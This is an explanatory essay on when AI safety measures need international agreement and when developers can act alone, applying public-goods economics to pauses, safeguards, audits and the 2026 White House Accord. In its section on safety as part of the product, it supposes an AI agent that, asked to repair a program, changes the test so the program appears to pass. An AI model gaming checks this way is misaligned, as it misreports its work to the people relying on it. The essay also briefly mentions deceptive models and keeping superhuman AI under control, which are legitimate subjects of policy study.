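# When AI safety needs international agreement and when companies can act alone

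## The question, and the levels at which a safety problem can be handled

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Much of the work falls to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some safety measures work when a single company adopts them, while others achieve little unless every leading developer or every leading state does the same. A developer that confuses the two may wait for a treaty before taking measures it could take today, or may give up its competitive position for little safety benefit by acting alone where only joint action works.

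A company can filter its own chatbot's answers about weapons without a rival's consent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse a model to build such a weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". A filter on one product cannot make weapons advice unobtainable, because a person whom one chatbot refuses can try another. But the filter still works on its own product, even if competitors are careless.

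A company can also slow its own research without asking anyone, even while its rivals carry on. Anthropic did something close to this in November 2026, when it put off training its next model by at least six weeks. But if the aim is to gain time before AI systems reach some dangerous level of ability, the date that matters is when the first developer gets there, and once the leader slows down, that date depends on the developer behind it. American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, Amodei wrote in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

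In a post of 4 June 2026, which Scientific American covered in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, Anthropic wrote that the world would do well to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. It added, in words quoted by the newspaper Dawn, that a pause by one lab "is achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less", since it would mainly change who the front-runner is. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this reasoning ignores many of the effects a lone pause could have. Given this disagreement, we can say only that slowing alone may achieve little.

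### Safety components and levels of governance

A *safety component* is one separable part of the AI safety problem. Examples include filtering answers about weapons, limiting the pace of development, and securing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run.

The unit has to be this small because a single decision often combines several components. Amodei said the main purposes of Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, were to secure the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Tighter security protects Anthropic's weights whatever other companies do, but whether the slower pace gains time for everybody depends heavily on what they do. We can't clearly answer whether the delay can work alone without separating these components.

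A *level of governance* is a matter of who decides on a measure and who enforces it. There are five:

- a company, as when each of 12 developers published or updated its own plan for managing the risks of more capable models in 2025;
- an industry, as when six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*;
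- a state, as with China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0;
- a group of allied states, as with the reporting framework that the G7 countries set up under their Hiroshima AI Process;
- rival states together, as when the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

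Some measures are hard to assign to a single level. The September accord was hosted by a government and signed by a president, but it is an industry measure because enforcement stays with the companies. It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

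A measure at the top of the list can be weaker than one at the bottom, such as a company's own filter. The channel between Washington and Beijing is at the top, but in mid-November 2026 public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Developers have begun to sort their proposals in roughly this way. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps towards *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without necessarily stopping. First, Anthropic would act alone, giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards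 and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. The second step combines the industry, the state and the allied states. These are better treated separately, because a government can bind companies that do not want to join an industry body, which can bind only its members.

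### Why a developer may do too little

Economists have a set of terms for situations in which sensible decisions by each party add up to a bad result for all.

An *externality* is a harm or benefit that a decision-maker leaves out of account because it falls on other people. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that lets people create sexual images of someone without that person's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that isn't reflected in the company's costs, so the company has too little reason to spend money on prevention. Markets are better at getting companies to protect their customers than to protect strangers. People would not pay much for a car without working brakes, as Askell, Brundage and Clark note in OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019).

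Benefits can spill over as well. A *public good* is something that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's enjoyment doesn't use up. A published method for making models safer is close to a pure public good, because any developer can adopt it without leaving less for others.

*Free-riding* means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a piece of safety research costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $20 million, so the research is worth doing. But a developer that pays for it alone spends $10 million to gain $4 million. Each developer does best if another pays, and if all five reason this way, none of them funds the research.

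A *race to the bottom* occurs when competitors cut safety because each fears losing ground to the others. Askell, Brundage and Clark describe an imaginary company with a very accurate image-recognition model. The company knows its engineers have not yet tested the model properly in real conditions. But it fears that a competitor will reach the market first, so it releases the model and hopes its limited in-house testing will be enough. Every company in such a market might prefer that all of them test thoroughly, but many believe they would fall too far behind if they did so alone.

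Free-riding and racing are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. A free-rider saves money at others' expense and would continue to do so even if it trusted them completely. A racing company may be willing to pay for safety if its competitors do too, but it lacks assurance that they will. The OpenAI paper accordingly defines cooperation as developers taking appropriate precautions while they continue to compete, which they are more likely to do when they are confident that others will. The textbook chapter *Collective Action Problems* concludes that making each AI system reliable is not enough, because developers and nations that pursue their own interests can still reach an outcome none of them wants.

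States also race each other. According to Bengio and colleagues, a government may hesitate to impose safety measures that slow its own developers if it believes that other countries are not adopting comparable ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. In a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of this situation, each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back.

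### Who can act, who has reason to, and who can make others act

People arguing about the right level often confuse who can carry out a measure, who has a reason to, and who can make others do it. These can be different parties.

A developer can add the weapons filter to its own chatbot. Its incentives to do so are mixed. Most of the harm would fall on outsiders, but a scandal would also hurt the company, and several companies did add safeguards voluntarily. However, no developer can make another install a filter, so ensuring that *every* chatbot has one requires action above the company level.

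The gap between ability and reason is wider for slowing down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, who have a large say in how fast their companies go. The signatories wrote that every company and every country has a reason not to slow down on its own, because each is under "intense competitive pressure". They also wrote that the world is not yet able to pace the frontier as a whole, because it lacks the technical and governance tools, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the labs to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

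American antitrust law may leave frontier developers unable to agree to slow down together, even if they all want to. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a lab that decides on its own to pause faces little legal risk, because a case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. By Anthropic's own account, though, this kind of pause accomplishes the least. The legal risk grows as labs commit more firmly to one another, and Amodei concedes in the September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

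Governments usually hold the power to make others act, and one with a large market can use it well beyond its borders. Askell, Brundage and Clark cite a European Union directive that required electronics manufacturers to switch to lead-free solder if they wanted to sell there. Since the rule was a condition of access to the market, a firm that complied had little to fear from competitors that broke it. Industries can sometimes put pressure on their own members. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, the American nuclear industry created and paid for a private regulator, INPO, which evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry. Nobody has shown that AI companies would accept this kind of pressure from one another. Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators unilaterally, while calling on governments to require its competitors to use them too.

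None of this settles who *ought* to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. A company might be able to set the pace, and have good reasons for its choice, without having the right to choose for everyone else.

### Where international coordination comes in

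The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a shared official statement of the problem. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It starts from the premise that AI crosses borders easily. Companies often build a system in one country and deploy it in another, and the harm may occur in a country that had no part in building it. Of the notable AI models that appeared in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, so most governments have to deal with models whose developers are accountable to another government.

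Bengio and colleagues argue that without strong international coordination, countries will find it harder to handle externalities that cross borders and *regulatory arbitrage*, in which firms move to escape stricter rules. They will also find it harder to deal with large differences between governments' capacity to oversee AI, and with conflicting national standards, which can split markets or make safety measures less effective.

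But coordination also has drawbacks. It limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to try out different rules and can mean long negotiations between countries that want different things. It can also make it harder for a country to fit the rules to its own culture, economy and institutions. The paper does not conclude whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, partly because its brief excludes policy recommendations. It describes determining "whether and where international coordination is required", and what form it should take, as an ongoing challenge.

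Others have been more willing to answer, and they hold four broad views. Some would rely mainly on companies. They expect careful developers to set standards that competitors copy to win staff and customers. Others prefer national laws coordinated among allied states, because a government can compel every developer in its jurisdiction. A third group wants an international agreement. They argue that the gravest risks require commitments from rival states too, because rules limited to one bloc leave developers elsewhere free to continue. A fourth group would divide the problem into parts and assign each to the lowest level that can handle it.

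## How the type of problem points to a level

One way to find the lowest level that can handle a safety component is to look at the component's structure: whose efforts count, how they combine, and what each party would gain by holding back. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) write in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that "Solutions ought to be matched to the nature of the problem." They warn against wasting time and money by concentrating on individual firms when a component needs international coordination, or by negotiating an international agreement on something that single organisations can do perfectly well by themselves.

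### Barrett's five types

Writers on AI have borrowed their sorting from the economist Scott Barrett, whose book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) asks why countries manage to supply some global public goods and fail to supply others. He divides these goods into five types. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the long-term effects of AI, reproduced his table of them, which reads in shortened form:

| Type | Supply depends on | Example | Do countries need to cooperate? | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
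|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | the best effort, by one country or a group | defence against asteroids | often, to decide what to do and who pays | not normally |
| Weakest link | the weakest individual effort | eradicating a disease | yes, to set minimum standards for all | yes, unless countries only have to coordinate |
| Aggregate effort | the total effort of all countries | limiting climate change | yes, to settle what each will do | yes |
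| Mutual restraint | countries not doing something | not using nuclear weapons | yes, to agree on what not to do | yes |
| Coordination | countries doing the same thing | standards for measuring time | yes, to choose the standard | no, but enough countries must take part |

Every type needs cooperation at least some of the time, so that column does little to distinguish them. Enforcement distinguishes them better, and it is hard wherever a country would gain by breaking its promise. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* describes a scenario in which astronomers discover that a massive asteroid will strike the Earth in 25 years. A single country would have enough reason to pay for deflecting it, because its own people would otherwise die too. Nobody has to enforce a common way of measuring time either, because a country that kept its own would mostly inconvenience itself.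 With nuclear weapons, however, a state may see an advantage in using what others have renounced, and Barrett credits a strong taboo with preventing their use since 1945.

Weakest-link goods may need only coordination, or they may need enforcement. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. If health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts, the disease might still exist, despite every other country's success. But Barrett points out, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), that the last country with a disease has a strong motive to eliminate it, because it can then stop paying for vaccination. If that saving exceeds the cost of finishing, countries only need to coordinate. If it doesn't, the last country would rather not pay, and the others face a prisoners' dilemma that calls for enforcement.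 Eradicating smallpox had a one-time cost of about $100 million and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year.

The types also overlap. Protecting the ozone layer is both a sum of contributions and a case of mutual restraint, and Barrett treats it as both in the same chapter. The damage depends on the total amount of ozone-destroying chemicals that countries release, and each country would like to keep using some of them while the others stop. The list of five therefore mixes two questions that have to be asked separately: how efforts add up and whether the parties are tempted to defect.

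### How efforts add up

The distinction between the first two types goes back to a 1983 paper by the economist Jack Hirshleifer on what he called best-shot and weakest-link goods. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good was simply the sum of what everyone contributed. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to that paper, writes the weakest-link rule as a minimum. If x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ are the efforts of n parties and X is the amount of the good that all of them enjoy, the three rules are:

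- single best effort: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- aggregate effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Suppose we score three developers from 0 to 1 on how much care they take, and the leader gets 0.9, the second developer 0.8 and the laggard 0.3.

| | Maximum | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (0.9, 0.8, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| The leader rises to 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
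| The laggard rises to 0.6 instead | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

Where only the best effort counts, the leader improves the result for everyone by acting alone, and the laggard's reform adds nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, the leader's extra care makes no difference, and it could even fall from 0.9 to the laggard's 0.3 without changing the result. Under the sum, a unit of care is worth the same whoever supplies it, so acting alone does some good. But the leader can add only 0.1 more, while the laggard can add 0.7, so a careful developer that wants to do more will soon have to turn its attention to the others.

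This arithmetic gives the value of a contribution, but not whether anyone will make it. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models that choice for computer systems whose reliability depends on several people. Party i receives a benefit vᵢ if the system works, which happens with probability P(X), and each unit of its effort xᵢ has a cost cᵢ. It chooses xᵢ to make vᵢP(X) − cᵢxᵢ as large as possible. When X is the sum of everyone's efforts, a party that contributes stops when vᵢP′(X) = cᵢ, where P′(X) is the gain in probability from one more unit. The best total effort for the group is higher because it counts everyone's benefit instead of vᵢ alone, so people who decide separately do too little. In this case, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest free-ride.

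Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort, so each party matches it, up to the level it would have chosen for itself. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the ceiling. The parties can get stuck at almost any level below that ceiling, even zero, each doing little because the other does little. But Varian shows that they reach the ceiling if one moves first and the other can see what it does. So a developer that raises its standards in public may lead rivals that were waiting for others to act to raise theirs, though only up to the level the least motivated would choose for itself. If costs differ between parties, adding parties makes a system more reliable when efforts add up, but less reliable when the lowest effort determines the outcome, because a larger group is more likely to include a party with high costs.

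*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports laboratory experiments in which, as theory predicts, people free-rode least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. Barrett's view that single best efforts are the easiest goods to supply can still hold, because free-riding does not reduce supply if somebody pays anyway. For that to happen, Barrett says, the party with the most to gain must gain more than the good costs. If a $10 million research project is worth $4 million to each of five developers, none of them will fund it alone. If it were worth $12 million to one of them, that developer would fund it and the other four would benefit without paying.

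When a project is worth its cost to a group but not to any single member, the members have to share the cost. European governments did this when they set up the physics laboratory CERN under a 1953 treaty. So even a single best effort can need an agreement, although only about money.

### From asteroids to AI

The AI Impacts essay applied Barrett's types to "friendly AI", meaning a safe AI that is far more capable than people and works for the benefit of humanity. Like other global public goods, friendly AI has components of different types.

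One technical problem is how to give an AI system the right values and keep it under control. AI Impacts classed this problem, taken in isolation, as a single best effort, like asteroid defence. A government about to build the system would probably make a serious attempt to solve the problem, because doing so would be in its own interest.

Another component is mutual restraint. A government that controlled the first such AI might keep the benefits for its own country or its political allies, and protection against this depends on every government refraining. Governments that fear a rival will not refrain also have a reason to build the AI first, and in the resulting race they may put speed ahead of the technical work. The technical work, though the easier component, therefore depends on mutual restraint. The essay concludes that states would have to refrain from both seizing the benefits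 and racing. It discusses a world government, which it describes as unlikely to arrive in time, a treaty among the states able to build such systems, and a taboo like the one on nuclear weapons.

This analysis depends on the essay's explicit assumption that governments lead the development of AI. The author chose that scenario because Barrett's framework deals with the incentives of national governments, but noted that companies were actually in the lead. Ten years later they still are, which changes the analysis in two ways.

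First, governments have authority over companies. As Barrett notes, a state can tax its citizens and order its industries to cut pollution, usually without compensating them. No one has that authority over states, so agreements between them have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it worthwhile to stay in and to punish those that cheat. If all the developers in a race work under one government, that government can order them all to slow down. If they work in rival countries, no one can give that order, so mutual restraint depends on diplomacy between their governments.

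Second, a company has less to gain from preventing a disaster than a government that answers for a whole population. The asteroid argument holds only if one party's own benefit exceeds the full cost. That might be true of a government but not of a company, which counts mainly its own losses. But customers will pay for a model that does what they ask, so companies have commercial reasons to fund some alignment research, unlike asteroid defence. We expect them to do much of the research that also improves their products and to neglect the rest.

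### An ordered test

Barrett's types and Hirshleifer's rules suggest five questions. The order matters, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. *Who bears the harm?* If it falls on the developer and its paying customers, the developer already has a reason to act, and no one else may need to. If it falls on strangers in the same country, the government there can deal with it. Harm that crosses borders needs the remaining questions.
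2. *How do contributions add up?* For a single best effort it is enough to find one capable party that will pay, or a few that will share the cost. A weakest-link problem has to include every party able to cause the damage. For a sum, the large contributors are enough: Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book, observes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to matter.
3. *Is care costly relative to rivals?* If it isn't, a good published standard may spread by itself. If it is, promises need enforcement.
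4. *Can the others see whether a party complies?* If they can't, even a willing party has little assurance that it is not holding back alone, and the means of checking have to come before the commitment.
5. *What is the lowest level that covers everyone who matters?* Going higher brings in more parties to satisfy and costs something in local fit.

International air traffic shows how the questions work together. Misunderstandings between pilots and controllers kill people of many nationalities, and one pilot who cannot communicate is enough to cause a collision. A language rule therefore has to cover every airline on a route. The lowest level that covers them all is worldwide, so a United Nations agency requires controllers to speak the local language and English, and pilots on international flights to speak one of the two. The rule needs hardly any enforcement because airlines gain no competitive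 advantage by breaking it and failures are obvious at once.

The answer to the third question explains some results that the type of problem alone does not. Limiting climate change and protecting the ozone layer are both aggregate efforts, yet the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer worked and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases largely failed. Barrett credits the design of the Montreal treaty, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside and, from 1990, compensated developing countries for the cost of complying. Kyoto set limits only for the wealthiest countries and gave them little reason to comply. Anomaly accepts this as a partial explanation but adds that substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals were cheap, while clean energy was not. This suggests that research into cheaper AI safeguards could make an agreement easier to reach, though how much caution costs developers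 is disputed.

Barrett's chapter has an example for the fourth question. When the lung disease SARS broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, so other countries could not protect themselves. Within weeks the disease had spread around the world. The international health rules of the time did not require China to report it.

"Everyone" in the fifth question means all the actors relevant to the hazard. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of the ways AI could cause a global catastrophe, coordination depends on covering these actors and their relevant activities, but does not require identical regulation everywhere. If every developer able to create some danger worked in one country, national law could contain that danger even though the victims might live anywhere. The rules have to bind people where the danger starts, although people wherever the harm could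 fall also have an interest in them.

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem by examining nine areas of policy on data, computing power and models. It uses four factors that also appear in the *International AI Safety Report*: cross-border harm, regulatory arbitrage, unequal capacity to regulate and the need for compatible standards. Three of these fit easily into the five questions, but unequal capacity does not, which exposes a gap in the test. A party can be the weakest link because it lacks money or expertise, and threatening it with penalties will not supply either. Some poor countries, for example, wanted to be rid of smallpox but needed financial help. How best to enforce a rule therefore depends partly on whether a party that falls behind is unwilling or unable to comply.

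### A component can change type

Developing the polio vaccines was a matter of single best efforts. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin did it in the United States, with money from an American charity, and health workers have used the vaccines around the world ever since. But eradicating polio is a weakest-link task. Half a century after the vaccines appeared, the wild virus survived in places such as the border region between Afghanistan and Pakistan.

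Safety techniques for AI can change type in the same way. Suppose a laboratory finds a reliable method of detecting when a model is deceiving its users, and publishes it. The discovery needed only one success, but the method protects no one until developers apply it, and they may not if it is expensive or makes the product slower. If one deceptive system could cause a catastrophe by itself, adoption is a weakest-link problem. If the harm grows with the number of such systems, adoption is closer to a sum, and partial adoption still helps. The phrase "in isolation" in the AI Impacts essay is therefore an important qualification, because a technical problem that a single best effort can solve may become much harder when developers have to adopt the solution.

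There is recent evidence that adoption of safety methods is an obstacle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research priorities that drew on experts from several countries, says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It concludes that better methods are not enough unless developers also face stronger incentives and clearer accountability. It also says that coalitions are usually better placed to deal with AI risks than individual companies or countries, because the risks are global. The incidents alone do not establish this, because a developer that neglected a known method could have used it without a coalition, and its own government could have required it to.

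The practical answer is to ask the five questions about each technique twice, once about its invention and once about its use. The same applies to standards. Blomquist and colleagues treat the development of safety-assessment standards as an aggregate effort that needs broad participation, partly so that developers don't move to places with lighter rules. In Barrett's table, a common standard is a coordination good, which countries follow without compulsion. Both descriptions can be right, because many people have to contribute to a good test for dangerous abilities, and once it exists, developers may gain from all reporting their results in the same way. But if passing the test means delaying a product, a developer has a reason to avoid it, and developers can no longer be expected to follow the standard without compulsion.

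### Facts in dispute

People who accept the method can still classify the same component differently because they disagree about the relevant facts. For example, slowing AI development counts as a mutual-restraint good only if the parties would rather everyone held back than everyone raced.

Anomaly makes the related complaint that Barrett's book treats bans on genetic enhancement and on cloning for medical purposes as global public goods, though many people have no informed opinion on these techniques and some would welcome them. Anomaly thinks the term "public good" should cover outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral commitments. Someone who expects faster AI to bring cures sooner may regard a general slowdown as a loss. Calling the slowdown a public good gives that person no reason to think otherwise, so the case for it has to rest on evidence about the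 danger.

Other disputes concern the later questions. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of the research literature on AI safety and AI ethics, found broad agreement among writers on racing that competition undermines precautions. They disagree mainly about whether cooperation between developers and states can be made credible and enforceable. So they give similar answers to the test's third question but different ones to the questions about checking and enforcement. A writer who thinks cooperation can be enforced will assign a component to an international agreement, while one who thinks it can't may settle for national law, knowing that it leaves some developers out.

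### Where the public-good frame helps and where it misleads

Blomquist and colleagues argue, with qualifications, that it is useful to describe AI safety as a global public good. The description explains why companies underinvest in safety, and it gives governments a reason to spend public money and coordinate, with precedents in climate and health policy. It also allows for powerful states supplying part of the good out of self-interest, for example by enforcing standards that suit them. Blomquist and colleagues add that these states may set off more racing if they act without consulting one another.

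Blomquist and colleagues worry first that if safety becomes the business of all humanity, pressure may weaken on the handful of companies and states that build the most advanced systems. People can now direct clear demands at them. Blomquist and colleagues are attracted to building standards from the bottom up, as happened with nuclear power, aviation and food. The accident at Three Mile Island led to safety improvements in the United States before it contributed to international standards. This approach fits the rule of choosing the lowest sufficient level, but it assumes there is time to learn from local failures. They themselves expect safety measures to be far harder to add after deployment.

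Public goods are also supposed to be things we want everyone to have, but some safety research is not. Better tools for understanding a model's inner workings can improve oversight, but they can also help someone build a more powerful model. The paper lists work that developers can share with little risk of this kind, such as plans for responding to incidents, shutdown mechanisms and access controls. It treats much alignment research as riskier to share, along with methods for supervising systems on tasks that people find hard to check. The formula for a single best effort takes the maximum across all parties, which is correct only if the party with the best result lets the others use it. A government that fears a rival may prefer to keep a safety advance secret. A company may have less reason to pay for research if everyone expects it to give the results away.

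Their last concern is fairness to countries that use AI but build little of it. These countries are exposed to risks that start elsewhere, and they may see safety requirements as one more barrier to their own development. Developing countries raised the same objection in climate negotiations, and governments responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share the task but not equally. That principle is hard to apply to a weakest-link problem, where protection depends on everyone reaching the same minimum. A large laboratory might meet the minimum easily while a small one in a poorer country could not afford to. The poorer country's government would then have good reason to ask for money or technical help before signing.

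## The case for relying on companies

The first argument for leaving safety mainly to companies is that they know more about their models than regulators do. A developer's engineers watch a model throughout its training and can rerun a worrying test the same day, while a regulator usually sees only what the developer shows it. A developer can also withdraw a faulty model or tighten a filter within days. Governments take longer. The European Union, for example, adopted its current rules on defective products in October 2024, and they apply only from 9 December 2026. Developers also have their own reasons to take care, because a developer whose products fail can lose customers, staff and lawsuits.

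This view has supporters in the industry and in the American government. When several AI executives called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, other tech leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety by themselves, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Later that month, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, as reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

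### Safety as part of the product

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out the economic argument for relying on companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. An unsafe product can cost its maker money because buyers go elsewhere, injured people sue, or regulators impose penalties. If these costs are high enough, even a company that cares only about profit will invest in safety.

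Market pressure works only if buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Liability works only if courts can trace the harm to the company and make it pay, and regulation works only if regulators understand the product well enough to write sensible rules for it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield don't assume that AI meets these conditions. Much of their paper is about what to do when competition leads developers to spend too little on safety anyway.

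The argument is most convincing when the failure hurts the paying customer. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to repair a faulty program. The agent instead changes the test so that the program appears to pass. The firm will eventually notice and may switch to another developer, which gives the original developer a reason to fix the problem without a law or treaty.

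Lawsuits also put pressure on companies when their products injure users. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that her product-liability claims could go ahead, and later that year the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within days of a similar lawsuit in August 2025. Politicians and journalists were pressing both companies at the time, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause. But the companies made these changes far sooner than legislation could have forced them to.

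### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can raise safety standards as well as lower them. He calls this a *race to the top*, and it is supposed to work as follows:

1. A developer adopts a safety practice and publishes it, so that rivals can copy it.
2. Researchers who care about the practice prefer to work there, and rivals begin to lose recruits.
3. Customers start to expect the same from other developers.
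4. Rivals adopt the practice. The first developer has now lost its advantage and has to find something new to lead on.

Amodei's main example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that this research drew people to Anthropic, and that he encouraged recruits to explain their choice to the companies they had turned down. Those companies then started interpretability teams too. His other example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a 2023 plan that ties stricter safeguards to more capable models. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he said that publishing it had helped people inside other companies who were already arguing for something similar.

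His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said at a Wired magazine event in December 2025 that customers wanted safe products, and that businesses building on AI had little reason to choose a model that scored worse on reliability. She also compared Anthropic publishing its models' failures to a carmaker releasing crash tests.

These examples show that practices spread, but not why. OpenAI published its own risk framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, which is consistent with a race to the top. But the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish such frameworks. Interpretability research can also help a company improve its products, so rivals had another reason to take it up.

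A more recent case has the same difficulty. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. By 16 September, days after the essay appeared, OpenAI had made the same commitment, according to Huamani. That is fast for a change that lets outsiders watch a company at work. But OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements a few days before the essay, so it may already have been moving in this direction.

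Imitation also has limits. In Varian's model of weakest-link goods, followers match a visible leader only up to the level that the least motivated of them would choose for itself. We should therefore expect inexpensive practices, and those that please customers or recruits, to spread more easily than those that delay a profitable product. Amodei seems to accept such a limit, since he calls for government regulation in the same essay.

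### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House tried to get the leading American companies to adopt common practices without a law, through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities"). President Trump signed it, along with Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

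webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. It begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and it commits each company to four layers of control and audit:

1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, both in training and in use. The controls cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and they are meant to ensure that models do not break into computer systems.
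2. *An internal audit team.* A team inside the company makes sure that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. *An external auditor.* An independent outside body makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
4. *A committee of the board.* Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and they make sure that the company deals with what the auditors find.

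The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models improve.

Large companies already check their finances in much the same way. This has an advantage over leaving everything to the engineers, because a safety team that reports only to the executives in charge of a product launch is easy to overrule. Under the Accord, bad news also reaches directors who do not run the product.

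The weakness is that the external auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", in the words webindia123 quotes, and the company decides what is intended. If it set a low standard, inadequate controls could pass the audit. The company also finds its own auditor, and an auditor that hopes to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem, and after the Enron scandal the United States created a public board by law to inspect auditors.

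The Accord is voluntary, but it could still have legal effects. Its signatories describe it as "morally binding" and say that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, so it might bring a case against a signatory that falsely claimed to have these audits. American courts also treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires, although they can find a whole industry careless. If the four layers become usual practice, it will be easier to sue a developer that skips them.

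Another strength of the Accord is that its signatories did not have to agree on how dangerous AI is. Huang had played down the risks two weeks earlier, while Amodei was warning that development needed to slow, but both could sign a promise to audit their own models. No such compromise was available on the pace of development, and the first term Basu used to sum up the day was "press ahead".

### Sacks's argument

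In the two weeks before the signing, David Sacks, who advises Trump on science and technology and was the White House's AI "czar" until March 2026, argued for company responsibility. When Anthropic and OpenAI asked for help to slow down, he replied that they were the companies at the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In his view, product liability and market pressure already discipline these companies.

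Sacks objected most to what the companies wanted in return. Amodei had suggested exempting developers from antitrust law so that they could discuss safety and coordinate a slowdown, which Sacks said would let them form a cartel. He also opposed replacing product liability with a government approval process, under which a developer might answer an injured person by pointing to its permit. He told Bloomberg that companies have a basic obligation to make their own products safe and should not use it to bargain for exemptions, in an interview summarised in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

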